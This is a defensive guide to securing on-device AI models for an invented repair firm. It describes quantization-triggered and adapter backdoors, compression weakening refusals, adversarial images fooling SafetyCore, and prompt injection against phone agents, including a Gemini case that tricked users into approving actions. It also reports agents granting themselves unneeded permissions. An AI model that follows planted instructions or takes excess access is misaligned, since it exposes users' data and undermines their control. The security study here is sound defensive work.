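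Suppose a firm trains a model on ten years of its bids to recommend prices for new contracts. That model belongs on a server from the start, because a competitor with a copy could predict the firm's next bid and undercut it. Sales staff who use the model through a server could still leak individual prices, but the server can limit how many they request. The staff prepare their bids in an office with a network connection, so the firm would gain very little by putting the model on their phones.

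## Altered models and compromised model suppliers

Someone who alters the firm's model can make the app give dangerous electrical advice on every phone that gets the altered file, whereas copying the model leaves the original working as before. Keeping the model on a server is only a partial defense, because someone may have altered the model before the firm received it. Even a model that nobody has tampered with can behave differently after the firm compresses it to fit a phone.

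### From the supplier to the phone

Suppose the invented firm downloads a public base model, fine-tunes it, compresses it to 4 bits per weight and packages it for the app. Different people could change the model at each step.

| Step | Who could change the model | How the change could show |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account | Bad answers in tests; a different hash if someone swapped the file after publication |
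| Fine-tuning | A supplier of training data or add-on weights; the firm's own staff | Bad answers in tests |
| Compression | Whoever controls the conversion tool; rounding can also change behavior by accident | Different answers before and after compression |
| Packaging | Someone with access to the firm's build system | A different hash from the file that the firm tested |
| Delivery | Someone who controls the download server or distributes a fake app | A missing or invalid signature |
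| Loading | Malicious software that controls the phone, or the phone's owner | A failed check when the app loads the model, unless the attacker has removed the check |

A hash reveals only changes made after it was recorded. If the publisher put something harmful into the model before release, the hash will match, and the firm can discover the problem only from the model's behavior.

A backdoor is hidden bad behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a symbol in a photograph. The model works normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests can easily miss it. People often use the word more loosely for any tampering, but changing a model's weights can also simply make it worse at its job without creating a backdoor.

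A repackaged app, which someone has unpacked, altered and put back together, may still contain the original model. Huang and colleagues' survey of mobile AI security describes an attack that changed only the code that resizes, rotates or otherwise prepares images for the model. Checking the model file would not reveal this change, but the altered app would lack the firm's signature. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announces a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, which emphasizes agents and is open for comment until December 18.

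### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker with access only to the model file inside an app can add a backdoor without the training data or any retraining. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) attached a second, very small model to a finished one. When the small model detects a trigger object in the camera's view, a switch replaces the original model's answer with the attacker's.

The trigger worked 93.5% of the time on real photographs. The addition reduced accuracy by at most 1.4% and added less than 2 milliseconds per image, so users would be unlikely to notice it. The researchers also examined 116 Android apps and found 54 whose model they could easily replace. In one of their examples, a security camera ignores any trespasser who carries a particular object, which would worry a firm with 500 AI cameras. But the attacker still has to get the altered model onto the camera,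 and the experiment didn't include that step.

DeepPayload adds parts to a model's structure, and an engineer who compared the altered file with the original would see them. TYPHON, a newer attack that Huang and colleagues describe, rewrites selected weights instead. Like DeepPayload, it needs only the model file. It can degrade the model or add a backdoor while the model still works on ordinary inputs. The survey gives no success rate for TYPHON and notes that finding the few weights that matter remains difficult.

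Very small edits can change a model's decisions. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) changed 16 bytes in one of Apple's built-in models, which chooses between grouping events and showing the most recent one. The model's answer flipped on seven of eight test inputs and became a tie on the eighth. They did not see the system check the weights when it loaded them.

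This attack required far more access than a malicious app would have. The researchers jailbroke a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1 to remove Apple's restrictions. They also had to unlock the sealed system volume, a read-only area that the phone verifies at startup. Restarting the phone restored the original model, so an attacker who wanted the change to last would need control of the startup process, and could then do much worse things than alter a suggestion. The result matters more for models outside the sealed volume, such as one that the firm's app downloads separately. Apple's seal doesn't cover that file, so the app has to check it.

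### Backdoors that compression activates

Attackers can also use compression to hide a backdoor. Suppose a compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-size models turn into the same compressed model. An attacker can therefore publish a full-size model that behaves well but becomes harmful when compressed. A firm that tests only the full-size model would approve it.

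Researchers first demonstrated backdoors triggered by quantization in mobile models compressed to 8 bits, according to Huang and colleagues' survey. They have since extended the attack to language models. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes two altered models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. The attacker publishes the whole model but has no access to the victim's systems. At 16 bits per weight, neither model confused friend with enemy. At 8 bits, the models swapped 56% and 83% of the friend-or-enemy terms, and at 4 bits, they swapped 82% and 85%.

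The test messages were artificial, and the attack reduced general translation quality enough that a careful buyer might have noticed. The attack also depended on guessing how the victim would compress the model. One model prepared for 8-bit compression swapped 84% of the terms at 8 bits, 46% under one 4-bit method and only 5% under two others.

A firm can't rely on the attacker guessing the wrong format, because many developers use the same few. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) demonstrates an attack on GGUF, a family of compressed formats used by the popular programs ollama and llama.cpp. The attacker again has to train and publish the whole model. Across three models and nine versions of the format, the attack raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of planted content by 85.0 points, and the rate at which models refused harmless requests by 30.1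 points.

The most worrying result for the invented firm comes from *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker needed to alter only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that fits a public model to a particular task. The base model was genuine, and the attacker didn't know how the victim would compress it.

The tested adapters filter unsafe content, classify the tone of financial news, or select which software function to call. With the full-size base model, they gave the attacker's answer on at most 7.33% of the targeted inputs, and an untampered content filter gave the same wrong answer equally often. After the base model was compressed to 4 bits by five common methods, the rate rose to between 48% and 100%. After 8-bit compression, it was only 12% to 16%.

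The adapter responds to a whole category of input, such as questions about drugs, so it doesn't need a secret phrase. Its weights also look normal in size and general pattern. The firm could check its base model carefully and still install a backdoor by accepting an adapter from a contractor. All of these results come from laboratories, so they show what a dishonest supplier could do but not how often this happens.

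### Accidental changes from compression

Compression can also weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has tampered with it. This matters to the firm because a technician might ask the app how to bypass a safety switch. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a compressed model that still writes well also still refuses harmful requests. It covered six models with up to 7 billion weights, small enough to be relevant to phones. In the worst case, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 68 percentage points in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, while the model's main quality score rose by 8 points.

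Accuracy, like writing quality, is a poor guide to safety. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one medical test better than any other model when quantized to 4 bits, but its refusal rate fell by 17.8%. BioMistral-7B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, lost the most accuracy, so fine-tuning on repair work may not protect the firm's model from a similar loss.

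To test for bias, *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) asked models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and counted how often the models challenged it, corrected it or declined to continue. The table lists these counts as "rebuttals". The main models had 27 and 31 billion weights, which is large for a phone.

| Bits per weight | Change from the full-size model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Medical accuracy almost unchanged | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |
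| 5 to 8 | Refusals changed by less than 3 points | Kadadekar |
| 4, GGUF | Refusals changed by less than 3 points, but one of six versions failed the safety review | Kadadekar |
| 4, AWQ or GPTQ | Refusals fell by 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 versions while quality held steady | Kadadekar |
| 4, GPTQ | Medical accuracy fell by up to 19.7%, a safety score by up to 28.3% | *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* |
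| 4.0 to 8.5 | Rebuttals changed by −1.1 to +4.4 points | Ferrara |
| 2.8 or less | Rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 points | Ferrara |

AWQ and GPTQ are popular compression methods that use sample text to decide how to round a model's weights. They don't always make a model less safe. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of a set of harmful prompts before compression and to between 92.4% and 93.7% after compression with four methods, including AWQ and GPTQ. With a fifth method, SmoothQuant, almost all its output was invalid, which any test would catch.

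Compression may weaken safety behavior more in small models than in large ones. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that it raised a 7-billion-weight model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 3.0 to 4.4 percentage points but did not raise a 13-billion-weight model's. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 by about 22 points in the 3-billion-weight version and by more than 60 in the 1-billion-weight version. These are too few models to establish a rule, but the possibility matters because phones mostly run small models.

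Bias is a greater concern below 4 bits. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that stronger compression worsens stereotyping and unfairness, with less effect on toxic language. By Simon's figures, Apple's larger on-device model uses about 2 bits per weight. Ferrara didn't test that model, so it may not show the same drop. But the rebuttal rate of a 1-bit model fell 28 points even though its developers had trained it for that precision, so designing a model for low precision doesn't guarantee that it keeps this behavior.

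The firm should also check how many bits per weight a "4-bit" model uses. Ferrara found that two versions labeled "3-bit" actually stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, because compression tools keep some parts of a model at higher precision. Dividing the file size in bits by the number of weights gives a better figure than the label. For example, a 1.3 GB file with 2 billion weights uses about 5.2 bits per weight, even if it is labeled "4-bit".

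### Recording where the model came from

A model bill of materials lets the firm trace a bad component to every release that contains it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants organizations to update this record whenever the system changes and to be ready to replace or disable a component quickly. The invented firm's record for release 14 might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Public model with 2 billion weights; publisher and version recorded; hash matches the publisher's |
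| Adapter | Trained by the firm in May; no outside adapters |
| Training data | Work orders from 2019 to 2025, with alarm codes removed |
| Compression | 4-bit; tool version and settings saved |
| Files shipped | One for iPhone and one for Android, each with its hash |
| Tests | Both compressed files passed on June 12 |
| Approved by | Head of product |

The record doesn't stop an attack by itself, but if a contractor announces that someone tampered with its adapters, the firm can use the record to find out within minutes whether any release contains one. Without it, the firm might have to rely on developers to remember what they used. The firm can also require by contract that its suppliers provide their own records.

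### Testing the file that ships

The firm should run its main tests on the final compressed files, because earlier tests can miss both hidden backdoors and accidental damage. Where it has the full-size model, it should also compare the two. Li and colleagues propose doing this in their study of adapters. The tester gives both versions the same questions, sorts the questions into groups, and calculates for each group:

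share newly wrong = answers right before compression but wrong after it ÷ questions in the group

Suppose the firm asks 60 questions about shutting off the power before a repair. The full-size model answers 57 correctly. The compressed model gets 9 of those 57 wrong but correctly answers the 3 that the full-size model missed, for a total of 51. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, from 95% to 85%, but 15% of the answers (9 of 60) are newly wrong. The firm would reject the file under the 12.5% limit that Li and colleagues used for their content filter. It might allow no new errors for answers that could get someone electrocuted.

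This test caught the malicious adapters in 99% to 100% of trials and wrongly rejected honest ones in at most 4%, partly because its questions covered the categories the attacker had targeted. It would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a rare phrase, and it can't reveal one that is already active in the full-size model, because the answers would be equally wrong before and after. The firm therefore still needs to vet its suppliers.

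If the test fails, retraining the adapter on the compressed model may repair it. In the same study, retraining with up to 256 trusted examples reduced the attack's average success rate to less than 6% on every task. If the failure looks deliberate, the firm should replace the supplier's adapter rather than repair it, because a supplier that planted one backdoor may have planted others.

### Signing and checking

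Once the files pass, the firm lists the approved files and their hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key that ordinary developers can't access. The app contains the matching public key. Before loading the model, the app checks the signature on the manifest, recalculates each file's hash, and won't run if a file is missing, added or different.

*BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of language models, tested such a check. The check accepted the original model and rejected one with six parts altered by an attack. The attack left the model's memory table untouched, so checking only that table would have missed it. The manifest should therefore cover every file that affects the model's answers. The Canadian Centre's guidance extends this protection to prompts, rules and configuration files.

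Signing stops someone from swapping the model on the download server, and checking the signature when the model loads also catches later edits to the stored file. But a signature proves only who released a file, so if the firm unknowingly signs a model with a backdoor, all 10,000 phones will accept it as genuine. *BadEngram* notes that signing also doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over the signing or build system, or against changes to the model in memory after the check.

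Releasing the model's decryption key only to phones that pass attestation makes the model harder to copy and also catches some tampering on the phone. It keeps the key from phones with a modified operating system and, if the attestation also identifies the app, from repackaged apps. However, an attacker who has put a different model in the app doesn't need the key, so the server should also withhold login credentials when attestation fails. A fake app then can't download customers' work orders. For sensitive systems, the Canadian Centre recommends granting credentials only to devices in a trusted state.

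Ordinary attestation doesn't show which model an app has loaded. *AttestLLM* (2025) proposes identifying the model by a device-specific watermark in its weights. In a test with an 8-bit version of Llama 3, the check recovered 100% of the watermark from the genuine model, 94% when 4 of its 32 layers were replaced, and 85% when the entire model was replaced. A check that accepted a 90% match would approve the partly replaced model. Until phones offer something like this, the firm can have the app report the model's hash, as it already does for the inventory, though an altered app could report a false one.

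### When the phone's owner is the attacker

These controls work best when the attacker is an outsider and the phone's owner wants the genuine app. An owner who wants to alter the model can remove the signature check, just as a thief can remove MMGuard's checks, and then load any model. This is a particular concern for the firm's 3,000 personal phones because the firm has less control over their software.

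A technician who alters the repair advice would usually harm only themselves, unless others install the altered copy too.

The risk is greater if the firm relies on what the phone reports. Suppose a later version of the app examines a photograph of each finished repair and certifies that the wiring is safe. A technician paid by the job could alter the model so that it approves everything. Attestation would help, but it wouldn't stop a technician from photographing someone else's good work. The firm should run the approved model on its own server for a random sample of the photographs and send a supervisor to inspect some of the repairs.

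## Hostile inputs and assistants that act across apps

A technician can deceive a model without altering it by photographing someone else's wiring. A stranger can do so by putting a pattern in front of a camera or sending an email that an assistant will read. According to Huang and colleagues' survey of mobile AI attacks, the attacker may need to know only what kind of input the model takes and what its outputs mean. Also having the model's weights makes the attack much easier.

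### Images that mislead a model

An image model calculates its scores from the values of thousands of pixels. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can change those scores a great deal. An attacker with a local copy of the model can calculate which changes will work best, instead of guessing and checking what a server returns.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) demonstrates this on SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. The service checks pictures on the phone for nudity and other sensitive content, and Google Messages blurs the ones it flags. The researchers copied SafetyCore's model from a Pixel 6 and used the copy to find small changes to a picture that make the model misclassify it. They could get an explicit picture past the check or make Messages blur a harmless one.

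Google can't fix this like an ordinary bug, because a model trained to recognize one misleading picture would still misclassify countless slight variations. Training on many such pictures helps but often makes the model less accurate on normal ones. SafetyCore is still useful against senders who don't try to evade it, and it keeps users' photographs off Google's servers. But a company shouldn't rely on a model like this to stop a determined person who can get a copy of it.

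The attacker may not need the exact weights. *Smart App Attack*, a 2022 study, misled 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted public models. Huang and colleagues list it among attacks that exploit a model's similarity to others. The apps are old now, but developers still build on public models.

Among the firm's 500 cameras, the most worrying target would be one that controls a heavy gate. The SafetyCore researchers altered image files. Fooling a camera with a printed pattern is harder because the pattern has to work in changing light and from different angles. Even so, the gate should have a pressure strip that stops it on contact, since a printed pattern can't affect the strip.

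### From a planted instruction to an unwanted act

Tiny changes work best on images and sound, because nobody can change a word by an imperceptible amount. Language models are vulnerable to a simpler attack called prompt injection. An attacker plants text in content the model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the content as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts, but the model may still follow instructions in the content.

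Suppose a technician asks the phone's assistant to read the morning's work orders and text each customer an arrival time. A burglar posing as a customer wrote one of the orders. It contains a believable description of a fault, followed by a request to send the week's job list to a new scheduling address.

The assistant uses its permission to read mail, and the burglar's sentence enters the model alongside the technician's request. The model treats the sentence as part of the job and adds a step to its plan. The assistant then uses its access to the firm's records to open the job list, and its permission to send mail to email the list to the burglar, who learns which buildings will be empty and when. The customers still get their texts, so the technician has no reason to suspect anything.

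The same email does much less harm if the assistant lacks one of those permissions.

| What the assistant may do | What the burglar's email can achieve |
|---|---|
| Read that email and show a summary | A misleading summary |
| Read that email and send texts | False texts to customers, with little to disclose |
| Read all mail and the job list, but send nothing | A misleading summary; the list stays on the phone |
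| Read all mail and the job list, and send messages | The burglar gets the list |
| All of this, and operate other apps | Unwanted orders, bookings or changed settings as well |

The harm from manipulating Apple's built-in model also depends on what the app calling it can access. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the security conference organizer RSAC, reports that in tests with 100 prompts, researchers got past Apple's filters and made the model produce a result they had chosen 76% of the time. An attacker might have reached health records through a fitness app or family videos through a video editor. Apple hardened the model in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and RSAC found no sign that criminals had used the attack. The firm can use its inventory to find devices that still run earlier versions.

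### How often phone agents obey planted text

A phone agent is an assistant that reads the screen, decides where to tap, and repeats this until it has finished a task. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in emails, texts, web pages, social posts, stored files and the output of connected tools. They wrote 142 tasks across 13 Android apps, each with a planted instruction that fitted the task. Afterwards they checked the phone to see whether, for example, an email had gone to the attacker.

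When the six agents reached the planted text, they carried out at least part of the instruction in 40.4% to 66.9% of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and was also the best at getting through the tasks. MAI-UI-8B, a small model, had the lowest rate, but it never reached the text in 53 of the 142 tasks, so some of its apparent safety is probably a lack of skill. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so current ones may do better, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that more capable models are more resistant. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason at length raised its rate from 51.2% to 57.9%, because it carried out part of some instructions in tasks that it would otherwise have abandoned.

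In *MobileProbe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker keeps trying. They ran 83 attack cases in 12 apps on emulated phones, first with texts adapted from earlier benchmarks. Then a program rewrote each text based on what the agent had done, with up to 15 attempts per task.

| Agent | Success with reused texts | Success with rewritten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 85.1% |
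| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model that locates buttons | 8.0% | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl 8B, small enough to run on a device | 34.5% | 85.1% |

A supplier that tests its assistant against a published list could honestly report a 7% failure rate, even though a patient attacker would succeed far more often. Chen and colleagues wrote each instruction for its task, which probably also explains why their rates are so much higher than those for reused texts.

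The 85% success rate is close to a worst case. The researchers knew exactly what the user would ask and could watch the agent work, whereas a real attacker would have to guess the request and test the attack on another phone. Nearly half of the cases also used a fake dialog box in a tampered app and counted a tap on "Accept" as success. When the attacks used only text in messages, posts and similar content, the rewritten versions succeeded 78.0% to 81.8% of the time.

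An agent can also appear safe in a test because it took another route and never saw the planted text. When a human expert chose where to plant the text, GUI-Owl did not encounter it in 22.9% of cases. This fell to 6.0% when the program chose the location by following the agent's actual route. Anyone reading a supplier's results should ask how many of the "safe" runs reached the attack.

Switching models would probably not help much. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested agents built on five models with 1,111 samples of user-generated content, and the agents followed the attacker's instructions in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. The type of action the attacker wanted and the app where the text appeared mattered more than the model.

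How an agent reads the screen may matter more. Some agents use Android's accessibility functions, which describe the screen in text for people who can't see it. That description can include text that isn't visible on the screen. In *Not an A11y* (2026), attacks on one such agent, running the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, succeeded 80% of the time through notifications and up to 95% of the time through app content. Also giving the agent screenshots helped in some configurations, but several attacks still worked.

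Even without an attacker, agents take on more access than they need. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines agents that face ordinary requests for access to the microphone, contacts, location or files and grant permissions the task doesn't require. Most benchmarks reward finishing the task, and tapping "Allow" is often the quickest way to finish. An attacker who later plants instructions for the agent can then exploit the extra permissions.

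### Two weaknesses in Gemini on Android

In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach published *Gemini's Secret Affair*, which describes how an attacker could use a message notification to take over Google's Gemini assistant. Because Gemini on Android can read notifications aloud and reply to them, the attacker only had to send a message through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack and wait for the user to ask Gemini to read their notifications.

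Google already required the user to approve sensitive actions, but The Hacker News (2026) explains how the attack got around this. The assistant asked for approval in a form the user wouldn't hear or understand, then asked a harmless question aloud. When the user said "Yes", Gemini took it as approval of the sensitive action. This let the researcher, Or Yair, open a victim's connected windows, put the phone into a video call or save a false fact in Gemini's memory. The false fact then carried over to every device on the victim's account.

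SafeBreach reported the attack to Google in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that better content filters had blocked it. There is no evidence that criminals used the attack. Because Google made the change on its servers, users didn't have to update their phones. But Google may need to make further fixes, because Yair's team had previously misled Gemini through calendar invitations, and this attack got past the defenses that Google added in response.

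Only someone holding the phone could exploit the other weakness. Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) reported in July that Gemini on a locked Android 16 phone could send texts and restore permissions that the owner had revoked. Google had acknowledged the bug in May, but a fix was still pending when the article appeared. The firm should keep Gemini off a phone's lock screen until it can confirm that the phone has the fix.

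### Files that the phone opens by itself

AI features can also expose a phone to ordinary software flaws, even when no one misleads a model. Google Messages transcribes voice messages when they arrive, so the phone runs a stranger's file through its audio decoders before the user does anything. On the Pixel 9, a second process decodes the same audio, apparently to make messages searchable.

Project Zero (2026), a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, used this route to take over the core of a Pixel 9's operating system. The attack needed only two flaws, one in a Dolby audio decoder and one in a driver. After several weeks of preparation, finding each flaw took less than two days, and building the attack took about 11 more weeks of work. A criminal group or a government could easily put in that much work.

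The Dolby decoder handles formats that films and television use but Android phones can't record in. Users would have lost almost nothing if automatic transcription had left it out. Project Zero recommends that phone makers review how each new feature changes what an attacker can reach without the user tapping anything, and it expects AI features to expose a lot more.

The patches were slow. The team reported the Dolby flaw on June 26, 2025, and Samsung released the first fix for any Android phone 139 days later. Pixel owners waited another 54 days, and by then the flaw had been public for 82 days. Google had rated it only "moderate", partly because the decoder runs with limited privileges, but Google now plans to rate such flaws "critical". The team later attacked the Pixel 10 through the same audio route, according to VPNCentral's *Google Project Zero details zero-click exploit chain for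 Pixel 10 devices*, and Google fixed the driver flaw used in that attack in February 2026. The firm should check the date of each phone's security patch as well as its Android version.

### Controls, from strongest to weakest

Removing a permission is the strongest control because it works even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. For example, an assistant without permission to send messages can't send the job list to a burglar. This is less convenient because technicians have to write their own texts.

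This control fails if the permission comes back through a bug like the one on the lock screen, an agent that taps "Allow", or an update that adds a new ability. Some permissions are also too broad. Android's "Notification read, reply & control" is a single switch, so a technician who wants to hear messages while driving may also have to let the assistant answer them.

The next strongest control is to separate reading from acting. One part of the app reads the email and can only fill in a form with, say, a job number, a fault code and a preferred date. Another part acts on the form and never receives the email. The burglar's request for the job list doesn't reach the second part because the form has no field for it.

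The developers have to choose the fields in advance, so the app can't handle unusual requests. A firm that only uses Gemini can't make this change, and an agent that operates other apps is hard to divide because it has to read each screen to decide where to tap. The separation fails if someone later adds a "notes" field that the acting part reads. An attacker can also enter a false value, such as another customer's job number, so the app should check each value against the firm's own records.

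Requiring confirmation is weaker because it depends on the user's attention. Suppose 10,000 technicians each approve 20 actions a day on their phones, and one request in 100,000 is malicious. Together they would receive an average of two malicious requests a day, but each technician would see one only about every 20 years and would have stopped reading the requests long before then.

Confirmation works better if the app asks only before rare and serious actions. Ordinary code should write the question, using the actual recipient and content, because the Gemini attack worked by letting planted text shape what the user heard. Google's help page, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, says the assistant aims to ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address, and may hand over to the user for passwords and payments. The page also tells users that watching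 the task is their most important protection, but that is a lot to expect when the feature keeps working after they close the chat.

Filtering content is the weakest of these controls, though it is cheap and stops careless attacks. Google (2025) uses models to look for malicious instructions and removes suspicious links, alongside other defenses such as user confirmation. A filter on a server can also improve overnight, as Google's did. But attackers can reword their text until it passes, and every filter blocks some legitimate messages. If the firm's technicians receive 40,000 work orders a day and the filter wrongly stops 1%, someone has to deal with 400 blocked orders a day.

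Telling the model to distrust what it reads has similar limits. When Chen and colleagues added such a warning, the attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the number of tasks in which Qwen3.5 resisted the attack and finished the job rose only from 58 to 60, while the number in which it resisted but didn't finish rose from 2 to 20.

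### The firm's app

The firm's app can only display an answer, so planted text can't make it send or delete anything, but it can still make the advice dangerous. For example, a work order might falsely state that the building manager has already turned off the power. A filter that looks for commands would probably miss this because it isn't an instruction, and removing permissions wouldn't help. So whatever the model answers, the app should show fixed steps, written by the firm's engineers, for shutting off the power and checking that the circuit is dead.

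Suppose the product team wants the next version to read emailed work orders, text customers and order parts. The model should only be able to send messages by choosing from a few approved texts, and the app should take the phone number from the customer's record. A separate step can read each email and extract the fault code and date, as in the form described above. Parts should go only to the firm's depots, and the technician should confirm any order over, say, $200 on a screen that shows the part, the price and the depot. A filter can hold emails that appear to address an AI so a dispatcher can review them.

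The new version would also receive attachments. To avoid repeating the mistake with voice messages, the app should open each attachment only after the technician taps it, and accept only the few photo and document formats that customers normally send. Technicians would wait a little longer for a summary.

Before the release, testers should plant instructions in invented work orders and spend several days rewriting the instructions that fail. They should also record whether the app read each planted text, so that they don't count an attack the app never read as one it resisted.

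Restricting the app's own model doesn't stop the phone's assistant from operating the app. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise*, Android 17 by default blocks AI agents from automating apps inside a work profile, but allows it on fully managed phones unless an administrator turns it off. A fully managed company phone may therefore be more exposed than a technician's personal phone with a work profile.

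## Keeping control of deployed copies

A fix for any of these attacks protects a phone only after it is installed. If the example firm learns that release 14 of its model gives dangerous advice about a common boiler, it may be able to correct the model in an afternoon, but technicians will still be carrying 10,000 copies of the old one. Deciding whether a fault justifies a recall is part of incident response. Once the firm has decided, its options depend on what has happened to each copy.

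| What has happened | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|
| A phone connects but hasn't updated | Refuse its login, or tell the app to stop the model |
| Nobody can reach the phone | Rely on limits already in the app, such as an expiry date |
| Someone has taken a copy out of the app | Cut the copy off from the firm's servers; the model itself keeps working |
| A machine acts faster than anyone can intervene | Rely on a physical stop installed beforehand |

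### How long a recall takes

Suppose N devices hold a withdrawn model. A share u of them never reconnects, and each of the others has the same probability p of updating on any given day. A phone still has the old model after t days only if it missed the update on every one of them, so the expected number left is:

devices remaining = N × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − p)^t]

With 10,000 phones, u = 0.03 and p = 0.25, about 1,595 phones still have the old model after 7 days and 302 after 30. Of those 302, 300 never reconnect, so waiting longer would remove almost no more copies. The firm's leaders allow three days, but about 4,392 phones would still have the model then, so updates alone can't meet the limit.

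Published data suggest that a daily probability of 0.25 is reasonable for iPhones but much too high for Android. *Who's left behind?* (Rula, Richter and colleagues, 2020) used web traffic to track about 35,000 applications from 2016 to 2020. The median app took 4 days to reach 75% adoption of an update on iOS and 38 days on Android. If u stays at 0.03, a daily probability of about 0.31 matches the iOS figure and 0.04 roughly matches the Android one.

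| Days after the update | Phones left, p = 0.25 | Phones left, p = 0.31 (iOS) | Phones left, p = 0.04 (Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,575 | 6,993 | 9,612 |
| 3 | 4,392 | 3,487 | 8,882 |
| 7 | 1,595 | 1,022 | 7,589 |
| 30 | 302 | 300 | 3,150 |

The data are several years old, and Android users may update faster now. The data also cover the general public, whereas the firm can push app updates to its managed phones. So the Android column is probably a better guide to personal phones than to company ones.

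### Where the formula is too simple

Earlier research has also assumed a fixed daily probability. In *Patch Me If You Can*, Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues (2017) studied more than 400,000 Windows computers. According to *Software Updates Strategies* (2022), they modeled users' delays with a geometric distribution, which follows from that assumption.

On phones, however, updating slows down once the most eager users have updated. Rula and colleagues followed one version of Chrome for Android that reached half of its users in 8 days. If each remaining user had kept the same daily probability of updating, adoption would have reached 75% after about 16 days and 90% after 29. It took about 81 days for 75% of users to have that version or a later one, and 423 days for 90%.

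Averaging over different groups of phones causes a similar error. Suppose each of the firm's 7,000 company phones has a 0.5 probability of updating on a given day, and each of its 3,000 personal phones has a probability of 0.04. Using the average, 0.362, predicts 717 old copies after a week. Calculating the groups separately gives 2,540, of which 2,277 are on personal phones. The firm should therefore keep separate figures for each group and base them on its own update records instead of guesses.

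The formula also leaves out people who connect every day but never update. Lin (2021), in *Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations*, examined 17 million Android users, apparently in China. Most existing users of an app installed a new version within days, but some, whom Lin calls "preservers", kept an old one for a long time or forever. For about 90% of app versions, preservers made up more than 20% of users. A few people went back to an earlier version after updating.

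If 20% of the firm's phones behaved this way, about 2,000 would still have the withdrawn model after a month. But unlike a phone in a drawer, these phones still contact the firm's server, which can reject their requests.

### Waiting for the phone maker

When the fault is in a built-in model or the operating system, the firm can't publish the fix itself. Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025. After 150 days, 66% of all iPhones were running it, according to 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). By June 7, 79% were, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). People may put off a major version longer than a small security fix. On the other hand, Apple counted only devices that used the App Store on the day of the survey, so it missed phones that were switched off.

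Android fixes usually pass through more companies. *Deploying Android Security Updates* (Jones, Yen and colleagues, 2020) found that phone makers and US carriers took a median of 24 days to release a security update, and that devices took another 11 days to install it. The 11 days may be an overestimate, because the researchers could see an update only when the device's user next logged in to a social network, which happened about every six days on average.

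The delay can be much longer for flaws in Android's Linux kernel. *Aftershock* (2026) measured it for flaws that its researchers had exploited on Android. In the eight cases where a device received a patch, the patch arrived more than 60 days after Linux developers published the fix, and in four of them more than 180 days after. Eight cases are too few to give a typical delay, but they show that the firm may need to turn off an affected feature for months.

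### Releasing in stages and going back

The easiest way to shorten a recall is to release the model to fewer phones at first. If the firm gives a new model to 5% of its phones and finds the fault before going further, it has to recall 500 copies instead of 10,000. With u = 0.03 and p = 0.25, about 80 of the 500 remain after a week.

The first group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose the fault affects one phone in 1,000 each day. In a group of 500, there is a 39% chance that it will affect at least one phone within a day and a 97% chance within a week, although someone still has to recognize and report it.

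Howell and colleagues suggest starting with tolerant users, such as system administrators. But administrators don't repair boilers in basements as the firm's technicians do, so the first group should include technicians from each kind of job. Google Play can instead choose a given percentage of users at random. However, staging also delays good updates. If the new version fixes a dangerous fault, holding it at 5% of phones for a week leaves the other 95% exposed during that time.

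When a developer halts a staged release on Google Play, users who already have the new version keep it, according to Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*. In May 2025, Google announced a way to halt releases that had already reached 100% of users, which developers previously couldn't do. After such a halt, Google Play offers the previous version to new users and to anyone who hasn't installed the halted one. Google's *Halting a fully rolled-out release* warns that this may not help much if most users have already updated.

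To roll back phones that have release 14, the firm therefore has to publish a release 15 that contains the model from release 13. It should keep that older model tested and ready to package. In a study of Windows computers, Sarabi and colleagues found that how quickly vendors released patches mattered more to security than how quickly users installed them.

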